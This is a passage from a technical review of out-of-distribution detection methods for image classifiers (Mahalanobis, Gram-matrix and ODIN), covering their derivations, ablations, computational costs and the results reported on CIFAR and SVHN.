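The softmax probability is the same at the mean of A as at a point forty standard deviations above it, and higher at a point ten standard deviations to the left. An abnormal image can have a high softmax probability just because it lies far from the boundary between classes, which is Lee and colleagues' argument for working in feature space.

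They describe the score as measuring the log of the probability density. For a single class this holds up to constants, since

$$\log\mathcal N(z\mid\mu_c,\Sigma)=-\tfrac12 d_c^2-\tfrac12\log\det(2\pi\Sigma),$$

and with a tied covariance the last term is the same for all classes. (With separate covariances it would differ, and ranking by distance alone would be wrong.) The density of all the training classes together is a sum over classes, however, not just the contribution of the nearest one. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) therefore replaces the maximum with a log-sum-exp, which is exact for equally common classes. The two differ by at most log k for k classes, or 2.3 for ten classes. In a Gaussian model with 512 features, half the squared distance would average 256 and typically vary by about 16 from image to image, so the approximation matters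 little.

### Why the converse fails

The derivation shows that Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues need the converse, because they have a trained softmax network and want to know how its features are distributed. They write cautiously that the features "might also follow" the class-conditional Gaussian distribution.

A softmax posterior does not imply Gaussian classes. *cs229 notes2*, notes on Stanford's machine-learning course, states this for the two-class case, and Stanford's *lecture5 live notes* include a counterexample with Poisson distributions. If x has a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda_0$ in one class and $\lambda_1$ in the other, the log of the ratio of the two probabilities is $x\log(\lambda_1/\lambda_0)-(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)$. This is linear in x, so the posterior is logistic (softmax with two classes), although neither class is Gaussian.

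Even if the classes were Gaussian, the softmax weights would not determine the covariance. Suppose the vertical variance in the example were 25 instead of 0.25, with the same means. The weights, biases and class probabilities would stay the same, but the squared distance from (0, 2) to A would fall from 16 to 0.16. The supplement by Lee and colleagues gives the general result. Given the weights $w_c$ and a covariance matrix Σ, setting $\mu_c=\Sigma w_c$ and adjusting the priors reproduces the softmax classifier's decisions. They use this to build a hybrid classifier, but it also means that many different Gaussian models fit the same network.

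With ten classes, the softmax probabilities depend on the features only through the differences between the ten weight vectors, which span at most nine directions. In a 512-dimensional layer, the other 503 or more directions don't affect the class probabilities, but they all count in the Mahalanobis distance. Kamoi and Kobayashi attribute most of the detector's success to directions that matter little for classification.

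### The evidence for Gaussian features

Since the theory cannot settle the matter, the case for Gaussian features has to come from measurements. Lee and colleagues offer two. They classified test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance, without using the network's own softmax layer, and compared the accuracies:

| Network | Training set | Softmax accuracy | Nearest-mean accuracy |
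|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 77.6% | 74.0% |
| DenseNet | SVHN | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| ResNet | SVHN | 96.6% | 96.6% |

The two differ by no more than about half a percentage point, except for DenseNet on CIFAR-100. On the thousand classes of ImageNet, where the comparison also accounted for the frequency of each class, the gap was 2.2 points for ResNet-101 and 5.4 points for ResNet-18.

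They also plotted the last-layer features of CIFAR-10 test images with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that neighbours stay close together. The ten classes formed clearly separate clusters.

Both results show that the classes are well separated and that the class means are good representatives, but they provide little evidence about the shape of the classes. Accuracy depends only on which mean is nearest, whereas detection depends on how far away that mean is. In the example, the vertical variance could change a hundredfold without changing any predicted label. A t-SNE plot distorts the sizes and shapes of clusters, so it cannot show whether they are Gaussian or share a covariance.

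The conference referees of Lee and colleagues' paper raised much the same objections. One wrote that the paper did not analyse whether the Gaussian assumption was reasonable, doubted that the assumption would hold except very deep in the network, and asked why every class should have the same covariance. Another called the t-SNE visualisation "kind of obvious" and wanted a better explanation for such a large improvement over earlier detectors.

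Later measurements mostly contradict the assumptions. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) found that classes had visibly different covariances even in the final layers of a very simple network, and warned that features nearer the input may be far from normally distributed.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested in more detail whether each class's features are Gaussian and whether all classes share one covariance. Using last-layer features from networks trained on ImageNet, they fitted the class means and tied covariance, sampled artificial features from the resulting Gaussians, and compared their lengths with those of the real features. For SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, the real lengths varied far more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails that a Gaussian would not produce. The variances of individual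 classes also differed substantially from the tied estimate. A ViT with a different training recipe came much closer to both assumptions.

The second network was the better detector. On NINCO, a set of OOD images for ImageNet classifiers, the Mahalanobis score had a TNR95 of 68.7% with the ViT and 41.8% with SwinV2-B, even though SwinV2-B classifies ImageNet more accurately. So the assumptions seem to matter for detection, and classification accuracy is a poor guide to whether they hold. Both networks are much larger than the CIFAR ones, though, so these results don't show how closely the features of DenseNet-100 or ResNet-34 follow a Gaussian.

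The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an image's features are relative to the typical spread of the training features. It can be useful even if it is not a log-density, and one can test how well it detects OOD images without assuming that the classes are Gaussian.

### Perturbation and layer weights

The input perturbation follows ODIN's, but raises the Mahalanobis score instead of the softmax probability. The gain is again about ε times the 1-norm of the score's gradient, and by the chain rule that gradient is

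$$\nabla_x M_\ell=-2\,J_\ell^{\top}\hat\Sigma_\ell^{-1}\big(f_\ell(x)-\hat\mu_{\ell,\hat c}\big),$$

where $J_\ell$ contains the derivative of each feature with respect to each pixel. The last factor grows with the distance from the class mean. If images differed only in that distance, the perturbation would raise the scores of the more distant ones by more and so narrow the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. Any improvement must therefore depend on differences in how the features respond to the pixels. Lee and colleagues do not investigate this, and the referee who questioned the Gaussian assumption also asked why the perturbation helps.

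Each layer has its own gradient, and so its own altered image. One forward pass finds the nearest class means at every layer, but each layer then needs a backward pass and another forward pass. Four layers therefore need nine passes, compared with three for ODIN. Passes for early layers can stop partway through the network. All layers share a single ε, which Lee and colleagues choose from eleven values between 0 and 0.2.

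The layer scores are on different scales, since a layer with 64 channels has typical squared distances of around 64 and one with 512 channels has typical squared distances of around 512. Lee and colleagues find the weights by logistic regression, using images labelled 1 if they are in-distribution and 0 if they are OOD. The regression estimates the probability that an image is in-distribution as

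$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-b-\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell M_\ell\big)},$$

which rises with the weighted sum, so ranking by one is the same as ranking by the other.

Suppose a familiar image has scores of −70 in an early layer and −500 in the last one, while an OOD image has −150 and −480. The last layer alone would rank the OOD image as more familiar. With weights of 0.05 and 0.01, the sums are −8.5 for the familiar image and −12.3 for the OOD image, so the familiar image correctly ranks higher. A layer that does not help can get a weight near zero.

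Lee and colleagues tune the detector by cross-validation on 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 images from the OOD set, so its weights depend on which OOD images they use.

### What each component contributes

To measure the components separately, Lee and colleagues ran the detector with and without each one, using ResNet-34 and CIFAR-10 vs SVHN.

| Detector | TNR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 32.5% | 89.9% |
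| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer with perturbation | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers with perturbation | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The bare distance is better than the softmax baseline but much worse than ODIN, which flags 32 percentage points more of the SVHN images. Lee and colleagues emphasise the improvement over the baseline, but it may be smaller than they report. Sastry and Oore give a higher baseline TNR95 of 50.5%, which would reduce the gain to four points, about the same as the gain in AUROC.

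Adding either component alone raises TNR95 by about 37 points, enough to overtake ODIN. Adding the other gains only four or five more points, since there is little left to gain. Together they reduce the share of SVHN images the detector misses from 45.5% to 3.6%.

The comparison is slightly uneven because only some of the detectors were tuned on SVHN images. The bare distance has no settings beyond its threshold, and its means and covariance come entirely from the training images. ODIN's temperature and perturbation size were the ones that worked best on a tuning sample that included 1,000 SVHN images. The three stronger versions of the Mahalanobis detector used the same sample to choose ε, the layer weights or both. On this pair, the distance beats ODIN only when it is also tuned on examples of the images it has to detect.

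The table also does not show how much of the final result is due to the Mahalanobis distance. One referee asked whether the gain came from the distance, the hidden features, the use of several layers or the logistic regression. Answering that would require, for example, running the Euclidean distance with the same perturbation and combination of layers, but the ablation has no such row. The ablation also covers only one network and one far-OOD pair, so it cannot show whether the components contribute in the same proportions elsewhere.

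### Which layers detect which images

Lee and colleagues also measured the AUROC of each layer's score separately, using a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. Earlier layers often separated TinyImageNet and LSUN images from CIFAR-10 images better than the final features did. They suggest that low-level features retain more input-specific information, which later layers discard in favor of information about the class.

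Lee and colleagues do not list SVHN among their examples where earlier layers did better. The results for SVHN also appear to vary more with depth. In the plots on their poster, the AUROC axis starts at 60% for TinyImageNet and LSUN but at 30% for SVHN, which suggests that at least one layer did much worse on SVHN than any layer did on the other two sets, possibly worse than chance. An AUROC below 50% would mean that house numbers tended to be closer to the CIFAR-10 class means than CIFAR-10 test images were. Such a layer would make a plain average over layers less accurate, but logistic regression can give it a weight near zero, or even a negative one.

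Lee and colleagues also tested their detector on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a misclassification. They report that it beat earlier methods on most combinations of attack, network and dataset, and that early layers were again often more useful than the last layer.

The best depth also varies on other data. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) fitted weights for the four blocks of a ResNet on several tasks, tuning on a different OOD set each time. The largest weights were on early blocks for one medical dataset, intermediate blocks for another and later blocks for ImageNet. Even with ImageNet as the training set, tuning on two different near-OOD sets produced different weights.

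Many later users apply the detector to only one layer, which removes the need for layer weights and for the OOD images used to set them. Müller and Hein note that practice has moved to the features just before the logits, and *MahaVar* (2026) defines the standard detector that way, still with Gaussian classes and a tied covariance. A result labelled "Mahalanobis" in a recent paper may therefore come from a detector closer to the one in the 54.5% row of the ablation than to the one in the 96.4% row.

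## How the Gram-matrix detector scores an image

The Gram-matrix detector compares an image's hidden activations with those of training images that the network gave the same label. If the network labels an image "dog", but the image's activations in the intermediate layers fall outside the ranges seen for those training images, the image may well be OOD. Sastry and Oore describe this as a mismatch between the network's prediction and the activations that led to it. ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, as originally tuned, each need about 1,000 images from the OOD set for tuning, whereas the Gram-matrix detector takes all its settings from in-distribution images.

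Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) point out in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* that an image that fails a test for membership of its predicted class is either OOD or misclassified. If the network labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the Gram-matrix detector checks its activations only against the ranges for dogs, so it might flag the image even if those activations are ordinary for a cat. The Mahalanobis detector ignores the prediction and uses the nearest class at each layer.

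### The Gram matrix of a layer

Suppose a layer has n channels, and each feature map has m positions. Writing each feature map as one row gives a matrix F with n rows and m columns. The Gram matrix is

$$G=FF^{\top},\qquad G_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{m}F_{ik}F_{jk}.$$

A diagonal entry is the sum of one channel's squared activations. An off-diagonal entry is large when two channels are strongly active at the same positions. Sastry and Oore call the entries correlations, but unlike in a statistical correlation, they do not subtract the channel means or divide by the standard deviations. A channel with strong activations therefore tends to have large entries throughout its row.

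Summing over positions discards the location of each feature. The Mahalanobis detector also discards location, but it averages each channel separately, so it doesn't record which features occur together either. For example, two channels might have activations (1, 0) and (1, 0) in one image, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) in another. Each channel averages 0.5 in both images, but the off-diagonal Gram entry is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

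Gram matrices came to this task from image style transfer. In 2016, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge used them to repaint a photograph in the style of a painting. They changed an image's pixels until its Gram matrices resembled the painting's and its deeper activations resembled the photograph's. The matrices record which features occur together but not where, so they capture texture and brushwork rather than the arrangement of objects.

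### Higher orders

Sastry and Oore found that some OOD images had many tiny activations, which could add up to an ordinary-looking entry in G. To give more weight to strong activations, they raise each activation to a power p before multiplying, and take the p-th root of each entry afterwards:

$$G^{(p)}_{ij}=\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{m}F_{ik}^{\,p}\,F_{jk}^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The root keeps the orders on a similar scale. The detector uses every order from p = 1, the ordinary Gram matrix, to p = 10.

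One channel might have an activation of 0.1 at each of 100 positions, and another a single activation of 1 and zeros elsewhere. At order 1, both have a diagonal entry of 1. The first channel's entry falls to 0.1 at order 2 and to 0.016 at order 10, while the second channel's entry stays at 1.

If the activations are non-negative, each entry approaches the largest product of the two channels' activations at any single position as p increases. A diagonal entry approaches the square of its channel's largest activation, so high orders give nearly the same information as max pooling, which reduces each feature map to its largest value.

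Sastry and Oore stop at the tenth power because higher powers would need extra computation to avoid numerical overflow. The largest activation in the convolution layers of their CIFAR-10 ResNet was 6.5, and computing a diagonal entry of the order-10 Gram matrix requires raising that activation to the twentieth power, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁶.

The conference version of the paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2020), also describes the entries as moments. Apart from the root and a division by the number of positions, a diagonal entry of order p is the 2p-th moment of one channel, and an off-diagonal entry is the p-th moment of the product of two channels. The Mahalanobis detector uses only the first moment of each channel, its mean.

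### From training ranges to a score

The detector first collects its ranges from the training set:

1. Run every training image through the network and record the predicted class.
2. At every layer, compute the Gram matrices of orders 1 to 10.
3. For each predicted class, store the smallest and largest value of every entry.

Sastry and Oore define "layer" broadly, so by their count a network has many more layers than the four or so that the Mahalanobis detector uses. The Gram matrices are symmetric, so the detector needs only the diagonal and the entries on one side of it.

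For a test image with predicted class c, let a and b be the stored minimum and maximum of an entry for that class. If the image's value is v, its deviation is

$$\delta(v)=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }a\le v\le b\\[2pt](a-v)/|a|&\text{if }v<a\\[2pt](v-b)/|b|&\text{if }v>b.\end{cases}$$

The layer deviation $\delta_\ell$ is the sum of these values over all entries and orders. Layers with more channels have more entries and tend to have larger sums, so the detector divides each layer deviation by its average on held-out in-distribution images and then adds up the layers:

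$$\Delta(x)=\sum_\ell\frac{\delta_\ell(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{held-out}}[\delta_\ell]}.$$

The detector flags the image if Δ exceeds a threshold τ, set so that 95% of in-distribution test images fall at or below it.

The averages have to come from held-out images because a training image always falls within the range of its own predicted class and so always has zero deviation. Sastry and Oore compute the averages on a random 10% of the test images, evaluate on the other 90%, and average the results over ten random splits. After the division, each layer contributes 1 on average for a held-out image, so the average total equals the number of layers.

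Like the Mahalanobis score, the Gram-matrix score is a weighted sum of one number per layer. The Mahalanobis weights come from a logistic regression on in-distribution and OOD images, while each Gram-matrix weight is one divided by the layer's average deviation.

### A worked example

Take a layer with two channels and three positions:

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}4.12&2\\2&1.41\end{pmatrix}.$$

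The top-left entry of G is 1² + 0² + 2² = 5. At order 2, it is √(1⁴ + 0⁴ + 2⁴) = √17 ≈ 4.12. It approaches 4, the square of the largest activation, as the order increases.

Suppose the network predicts "dog", and the training images that it labelled "dog" gave the ranges below.

| Entry of G | Value | Range for "dog" | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 with itself | 5 | 3 to 6 | 0 |
| Channel 1 with channel 2 | 2 | 0.5 to 1.6 | (2 − 1.6)/1.6 = 0.25 |
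| Channel 2 with itself | 2 | 2.5 to 4 | (2.5 − 2)/2.5 = 0.20 |

With only the first order, the layer deviation is 0.45. If held-out images have an average deviation of 0.15 at this layer, the normalised value is 0.45 / 0.15 = 3.0. The full method would add the deviations of the other nine orders before dividing.

Suppose a second, wider layer has a deviation of 12, against an average of 10. Its normalised value is 1.2, and the total for the two layers is 4.2. Without normalisation the total would be 12.45, almost all of it from the second layer, even though the image is more unusual in the first.

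The score also depends on the predicted class. If the network had labelled the same image "ship", and the last two ranges for ships were both 1 to 3, every value would be in range and the first layer's deviation would be zero.

### How the ranges behave

If a layer's activations cannot be negative, an entry can fall at most 100% below its minimum, so its deviation in that direction is at most 1. Deviations above the maximum have no such limit, so an image with unusually strong activations can receive a much higher score than one with unusually weak activations.

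If a channel never activates for training images with a given predicted label, its maximum is zero, and the formula would divide by zero when the channel later became active. The released code, Vector Institute's *gram ood detection*, adds 0.000001 to the denominator, so even slight activity in such a channel produces a huge deviation.

The ranges depend on the most extreme training images, so a single unusual image can widen them, and adding more images never narrows them. DEEL's *Gram method*, a notebook for an OOD-detection software library, reports that the ranges can become so wide that many in-distribution and OOD images score exactly zero, and it uses quantiles instead of the extreme values.

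If test and training images followed the same distribution, any one entry for a new image would fall outside the range of N training images with probability 2/(N + 1). This is about 0.04% for a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 training images, and 0.4% for a CIFAR-100 class with 500. The full detector can still give most images a nonzero score because it checks many values. On the ResNet, even a shortened version checks 226,560 values per image, of which about 90 would be out of range for an average CIFAR-10 test image. DEEL's experiments used only two or six layers of small networks, which makes zero scores more likely.

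### Row sums, storage and computation

The number of entries in the matrix grows with the square of the number of channels. A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries at each order, and the detector needs a minimum and a maximum of each for every class. Sastry and Oore therefore replace each row of the matrix with its sum, which leaves 512 values. In the worked example, the rows of G add up to 7 and 4. They report that using row sums changes the results by less than 0.5%, and they do so in their main experiments.

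The released code for the ResNet shows how much storage this saves. The network has 16 residual blocks with between 64 and 512 channels, and the code records six sets of feature maps in each, 96 in total. Assuming four bytes per number, the ranges need the following storage:

| Stored values | Numbers per class | Storage for CIFAR-10 | Storage for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every distinct entry | 75.7 million | 3.0 GB | 30 GB |
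| Row sums | 453,000 | 18 MB | 181 MB |

The Vector Institute code also differs slightly from the method described in the papers. It sums each row and then takes the p-th root, whereas the papers take the root of each entry before summing. For order 2 in the worked example, the code would give 4.58 and 2.45, and the papers' method would give 6.12 and 3.41. Either statistic works if the same one is used for both the training ranges and the test images.

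The code's order of operations also allows a shortcut that it does not use. Adding up a row before taking the root gives

$$\sum_{j}\sum_k F_{ik}^{\,p}F_{jk}^{\,p}=\sum_k F_{ik}^{\,p}\Big(\sum_j F_{jk}^{\,p}\Big),$$

so one can add the channels together first and multiply each channel by that total, without ever forming the Gram matrix. The code forms the whole matrix and then adds up its rows. For the ResNet this takes about 4 billion multiplications per image, roughly three and a half times as many as the network's own forward pass. The shortcut would need about 27 million, plus the cost of computing the powers.

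The detector needs one forward pass and no backward pass, so even with full matrices it uses about as many multiplications as four and a half forward passes. ODIN needs three passes, and the Mahalanobis detector needs nine passes, some of them partial, for four layers.

Some later users have saved a lot of computation by leaving out layers and orders. *A semi-supervised Machine Learning search for never-seen Gravitational-Wave sources* (2020) used only first-order matrices, from 26 layers. *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (2023) also used only first-order matrices, and took them only from the outputs of activation functions. But the higher orders they left out usually improved detection in Sastry and Oore's experiments.

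### The twelve-way ablation

Sastry and Oore tested three parts of the method in every combination. They used the diagonal entries alone, the off-diagonal entries alone or the complete matrix. They measured deviation from the training range or from the mean, and they added up the layers with or without normalisation. The version based on the mean uses

$$\delta(v)=\frac{(v-\text{mean})^2}{\text{variance}},$$

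which is a squared Mahalanobis distance in one dimension. Summing it over all the values amounts to assuming that they are Gaussian and independent of each other.

The table gives the mean TNR95 over 24 far-OOD combinations of network, training set and OOD set. All versions use every layer and order.

| Entries | Ranges, normalised | Mean and variance, normalised | Ranges, not normalised | Mean and variance, not normalised |
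|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal only | 95.4% | 86.6% | 87.9% | 77.3% |
| Off-diagonal only | 95.6% | 90.1% | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Complete matrix | 95.7% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 83.3% |

Replacing the ranges with means and variances lowers the full method's TNR95 from 95.7% to 89.9%. Removing the normalisation lowers it to 90.4%, and making both changes lowers it to 83.3%. With both changes, the standard deviation of the results across the 24 combinations also rises from 5.7 to 22.0 points.

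The entries between channels add very little. With ranges and normalisation, the diagonal alone, whose entries describe each channel separately, reaches 95.4%, only 0.3 points below the complete matrix. The experiment used individual entries for the diagonal but row sums for the other two versions. This difference is unlikely to hide a large benefit from the entries between channels, because Sastry and Oore found that row sums and individual entries give almost the same results. They still recommend the complete matrix, since each kind of entry did slightly better on some pairs.

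In an independent analysis, Haroush and colleagues similarly found that the deviation function mattered more than the Gram matrix, which accounts for most of the computation, and that replacing the matrix with max pooling worked slightly better. This is consistent with the matrix's high-order diagonal entries approaching the square of each channel's maximum. Most of the detector's success seems to come from checking whether individual channels are unusually active for the predicted class.

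The off-diagonal entries matter more when the score uses means and variances. On the ResNet with CIFAR-100 vs resized TinyImageNet, adding them to the diagonal entries raised TNR95 from 68.0% to 84.2%.

#### Where ranges and normalisation help

Averaging over networks hides large differences in the effect of normalisation. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, normalisation raises the full method's TNR95 by 26 to 35 points on each of the four far-OOD sets, but the average gain for the other five networks is only about half a point. Normalisation therefore mainly protects against a failure that occurred on one network, and the ablation does not explain why the gain is so much larger for that network than for the DenseNet trained on the same images.

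Ranges help most when SVHN is the OOD set. On the ResNet with CIFAR-100 vs SVHN, the full method has a TNR95 of 81.4%, compared with 33.9% when means and variances replace the ranges. Sastry and Oore attribute this to the entries not strictly following a normal distribution, so the Gaussian score also makes familiar images look unlikely. Another likely reason is that the Gaussian score includes ordinary variation in every value, which the ranges ignore. The squared distance averages about 1 per value for a familiar image, and the random variation in hundreds of thousands of such terms can hide a few extreme ones.

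This is a disadvantage when an OOD image shifts many values slightly without pushing them out of range. That may happen with SVHN vs CIFAR-10, where means and variances achieved 94.9% against 85.5% for ranges on the ResNet, and 94.2% against 80.2% on the DenseNet. Sastry and Oore suggest that a better density estimate might improve on both methods.

### Which layers and orders matter

To find out which depths are most useful, Sastry and Oore built detectors from one section of the network at a time (four in the ResNet, three in the DenseNet), using all ten orders. Detectors built from earlier sections generally did much better than those built from later ones, and the difference was larger for networks trained on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues had also found that early layers often worked better for the Mahalanobis distance, so the pattern does not depend on Gram matrices.

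The images with the highest deviations also vary with depth. Sastry and Oore looked at CIFAR-10 images that the ResNet labelled as airplanes and found the ten with the highest deviations at each of the four depths. The outliers at early depths sometimes showed clear shapes on plain backgrounds, while those at later depths sometimes showed objects that were harder to recognize. This is only an impression from a few images, but it gives some reason to combine layers even when the early ones work better on average.

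To test the effect of the order p, Sastry and Oore used every layer but only one value of p at a time. Higher orders improved detection in 24 of 28 cases. Most of the gain came by about order 4, with smaller fluctuations after that. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, higher orders made detection worse on both networks, and they did not know why.

Even powers usually helped more than odd ones, possibly because the outputs of convolutions can be negative. Odd powers keep the sign, so positive and negative products can cancel in the sum, which even powers prevent. The diagonal entries avoid cancellation at every order because they are sums of even powers. Odd powers did better in some cases, such as CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 on the DenseNet. Using all ten orders avoids having to choose one, which would be difficult without OOD images to test on.

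### The preprint and the conference version

Sastry and Oore posted their preprint in 2019 and published the work at ICML in 2020. The detector is essentially the same in both, but they described their experimental results more cautiously in the conference version. In the main text of the preprint, they wrote that early layers and higher orders were more informative for all combinations of network and datasets, although the appendix lists exceptions for the orders. They qualified these claims with "generally" and "usually" in the conference version.

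The conference version also describes an optional step, which divides the total deviation by the highest softmax probability. An image with a confidence of 50% then gets twice the score of an equally deviant image with a confidence near 100%. Sastry and Oore say this slightly improves detection in some cases. The preprint mentions the division only in an appendix, for preliminary experiments that combine the detector with Outlier Exposure, a method that trains the classifier on additional OOD images. However, the main results seem to include it too. The released code for the ResNet trained on SVHN applies the division and gives a TNR95 of 85.8% with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the same as in both versions of the paper.

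The conference version adds a discussion of whether the detector works by recognising style, which Sastry and Oore doubt. Style transfer with Gram matrices works poorly on ResNets and DenseNets, yet the detector did slightly better on those networks than on VGG networks. Images with similar textures have similar first-order matrices in early layers, but their higher-order matrices, which matter more for detection, can differ. The detector also uses every layer, not just those usually associated with style. Style recognition would fit the detector's weakness on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, where both sets have a similar style, but Sastry and Oore suspect that the weakness comes from the way the detector measures deviation, and that the Gram matrices may contain useful information that the ranges miss.

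## The authors' own comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN

In 2017, Liang and colleagues tested ODIN against the softmax baseline. Lee and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis detector against both in 2018, and Sastry and Oore compared the Gram-matrix detector with the earlier detectors in 2019. Each group reported that its detector flagged more OOD images than the earlier ones on most or all far-OOD pairs. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the network and the training set, and some of the figures differ between papers.

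### ODIN and the softmax baseline

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on TinyImageNet, LSUN, iSUN and two sets of random noise, but not on SVHN. ODIN flagged more OOD images than the baseline on every pair of in-distribution and OOD datasets. The table gives the TNR95 for the two resized sets that all three papers use.

| Network | Training set | TinyImageNet, baseline | TinyImageNet, ODIN | LSUN, baseline | LSUN, ODIN |
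|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 59.2% | 92.5% | 66.4% | 96.2% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 54.4% | 74.5% | 65.0% | 82.4% |
| Wide ResNet-40-4 | CIFAR-10 | 37.7% | 50.9% | 45.5% | 64.9% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 17.8% | 55.7% | 16.7% | 56.0% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 20.8% | 44.1% | 17.8% | 43.5% |
| Wide ResNet-40-4 | CIFAR-100 | 21.9% | 44.9% | 22.1% | 50.0% |

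In telling LSUN images from CIFAR-10 images, the baseline does about equally well on DenseNet and Wide ResNet-28-10, but ODIN misses 3.8% of the LSUN images on DenseNet and 17.6% on the Wide ResNet. The Wide ResNet is the more accurate classifier, with a test error of 3.71% against DenseNet's 4.81%, so a better classifier does not necessarily make ODIN a better detector. Most of the difference in ODIN's results probably comes from temperature scaling, which on resized TinyImageNet helped DenseNet about twice as much as it helped the Wide ResNet.

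The smaller of the two Wide ResNets does much worse than the larger one on CIFAR-10, but slightly better on CIFAR-100. The abstract's headline result, a fall in the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3%, comes from DenseNet, the network on which ODIN worked best.

ODIN's largest gains were on random noise. On Wide ResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-100, the baseline flagged only 0.8% of the Gaussian-noise images, fewer than random flagging would, while ODIN flagged 99.0%. The baseline's AUROC on this noise was 84.3%. Nearly all the noise images therefore had a higher top probability than the least confident 5% of CIFAR-100 images, but a lower one than most of the rest.

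### The Mahalanobis detector and ODIN

Lee and colleagues trained DenseNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and tested each network on three OOD sets. They report that the Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN and the baseline on all 18 combinations.

Their results also show that ODIN's detection rate depends on the network. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, ODIN flagged 96.2% of the LSUN images as OOD using DenseNet but 73.8% using ResNet-34. The Mahalanobis detector flagged over 97% with either network.

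All the early SVHN figures for ODIN come from Lee and colleagues, who ran it themselves. These figures are less settled than they look, because they changed between an earlier version of the paper and the final one:

| Network | Pair | ODIN, earlier | ODIN, final | Mahalanobis, earlier | Mahalanobis, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 77.0% | 86.2% | 91.2% | 90.8% |
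| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 56.8% | 70.6% | 82.1% | 82.5% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 81.9% | 86.6% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 68.1% | 62.7% | 92.5% | 91.9% |

The Mahalanobis results changed by at most one point and the baseline's by at most half a point, but ODIN's changed by 5 to 14 points. The networks were therefore probably similar, and the more likely cause is a different choice of T and ε for ODIN. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN with DenseNet, the Mahalanobis detector's lead over ODIN shrank from 14 points to less than five.

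ODIN also did worse in Lee and colleagues' tests than in its inventors' when DenseNet was trained on CIFAR-100. Liang and colleagues, who invented ODIN, report that it flagged about 56% of the images in each of the resized sets, TinyImageNet and LSUN. Lee and colleagues report about 43% for TinyImageNet and 41% for LSUN. Neither paper explains the gap. The network and the image files are unlikely to explain it, because the two papers' baseline figures agree to within a point, as do their ODIN figures for CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis detector flagged about 91% of the LSUN images, so it leads ODIN by a wide margin, 35 points using Liang and colleagues' result and 50 using Lee and colleagues'.

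### All four detectors in one table

Sastry and Oore tested the Gram-matrix detector on the networks that Lee and colleagues released, and listed its results next to those of the other three detectors. The table gives their TNR95 figures as printed. Asterisks mark figures that appear to come from a different paper.

| Network | Pair | Baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
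| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 40.2% | 86.2% | 90.8% | 96.1% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet | 58.9% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 vs LSUN | 66.6% | 96.2% | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 26.7% | 70.6% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 vs TinyImageNet | 17.6% | 42.6% | 86.6% | 95.7% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 vs LSUN | 17.6% | 41.2% | 91.4% | 97.2% |
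| DenseNet | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 69.3% | 71.7% | 96.8% | 80.4% |
| DenseNet | SVHN vs TinyImageNet | 79.8% | 84.1% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| DenseNet | SVHN vs LSUN | 77.1% | 81.1% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 50.5%* | 70.3%* | 87.8%* | 97.6% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet | 41.0%* | 67.9%* | 97.1%* | 98.7% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 vs LSUN | 49.8%* | 82.1%* | 98.8%* | 99.6% |
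| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 20.3% | 62.7% | 91.9% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 vs TinyImageNet | 20.4% | 36.1%* | 90.9% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 vs LSUN | 18.8% | 23.2%* | 90.9% | 96.6% |
| ResNet-34 | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 79.8% | 98.4% | 85.8% |
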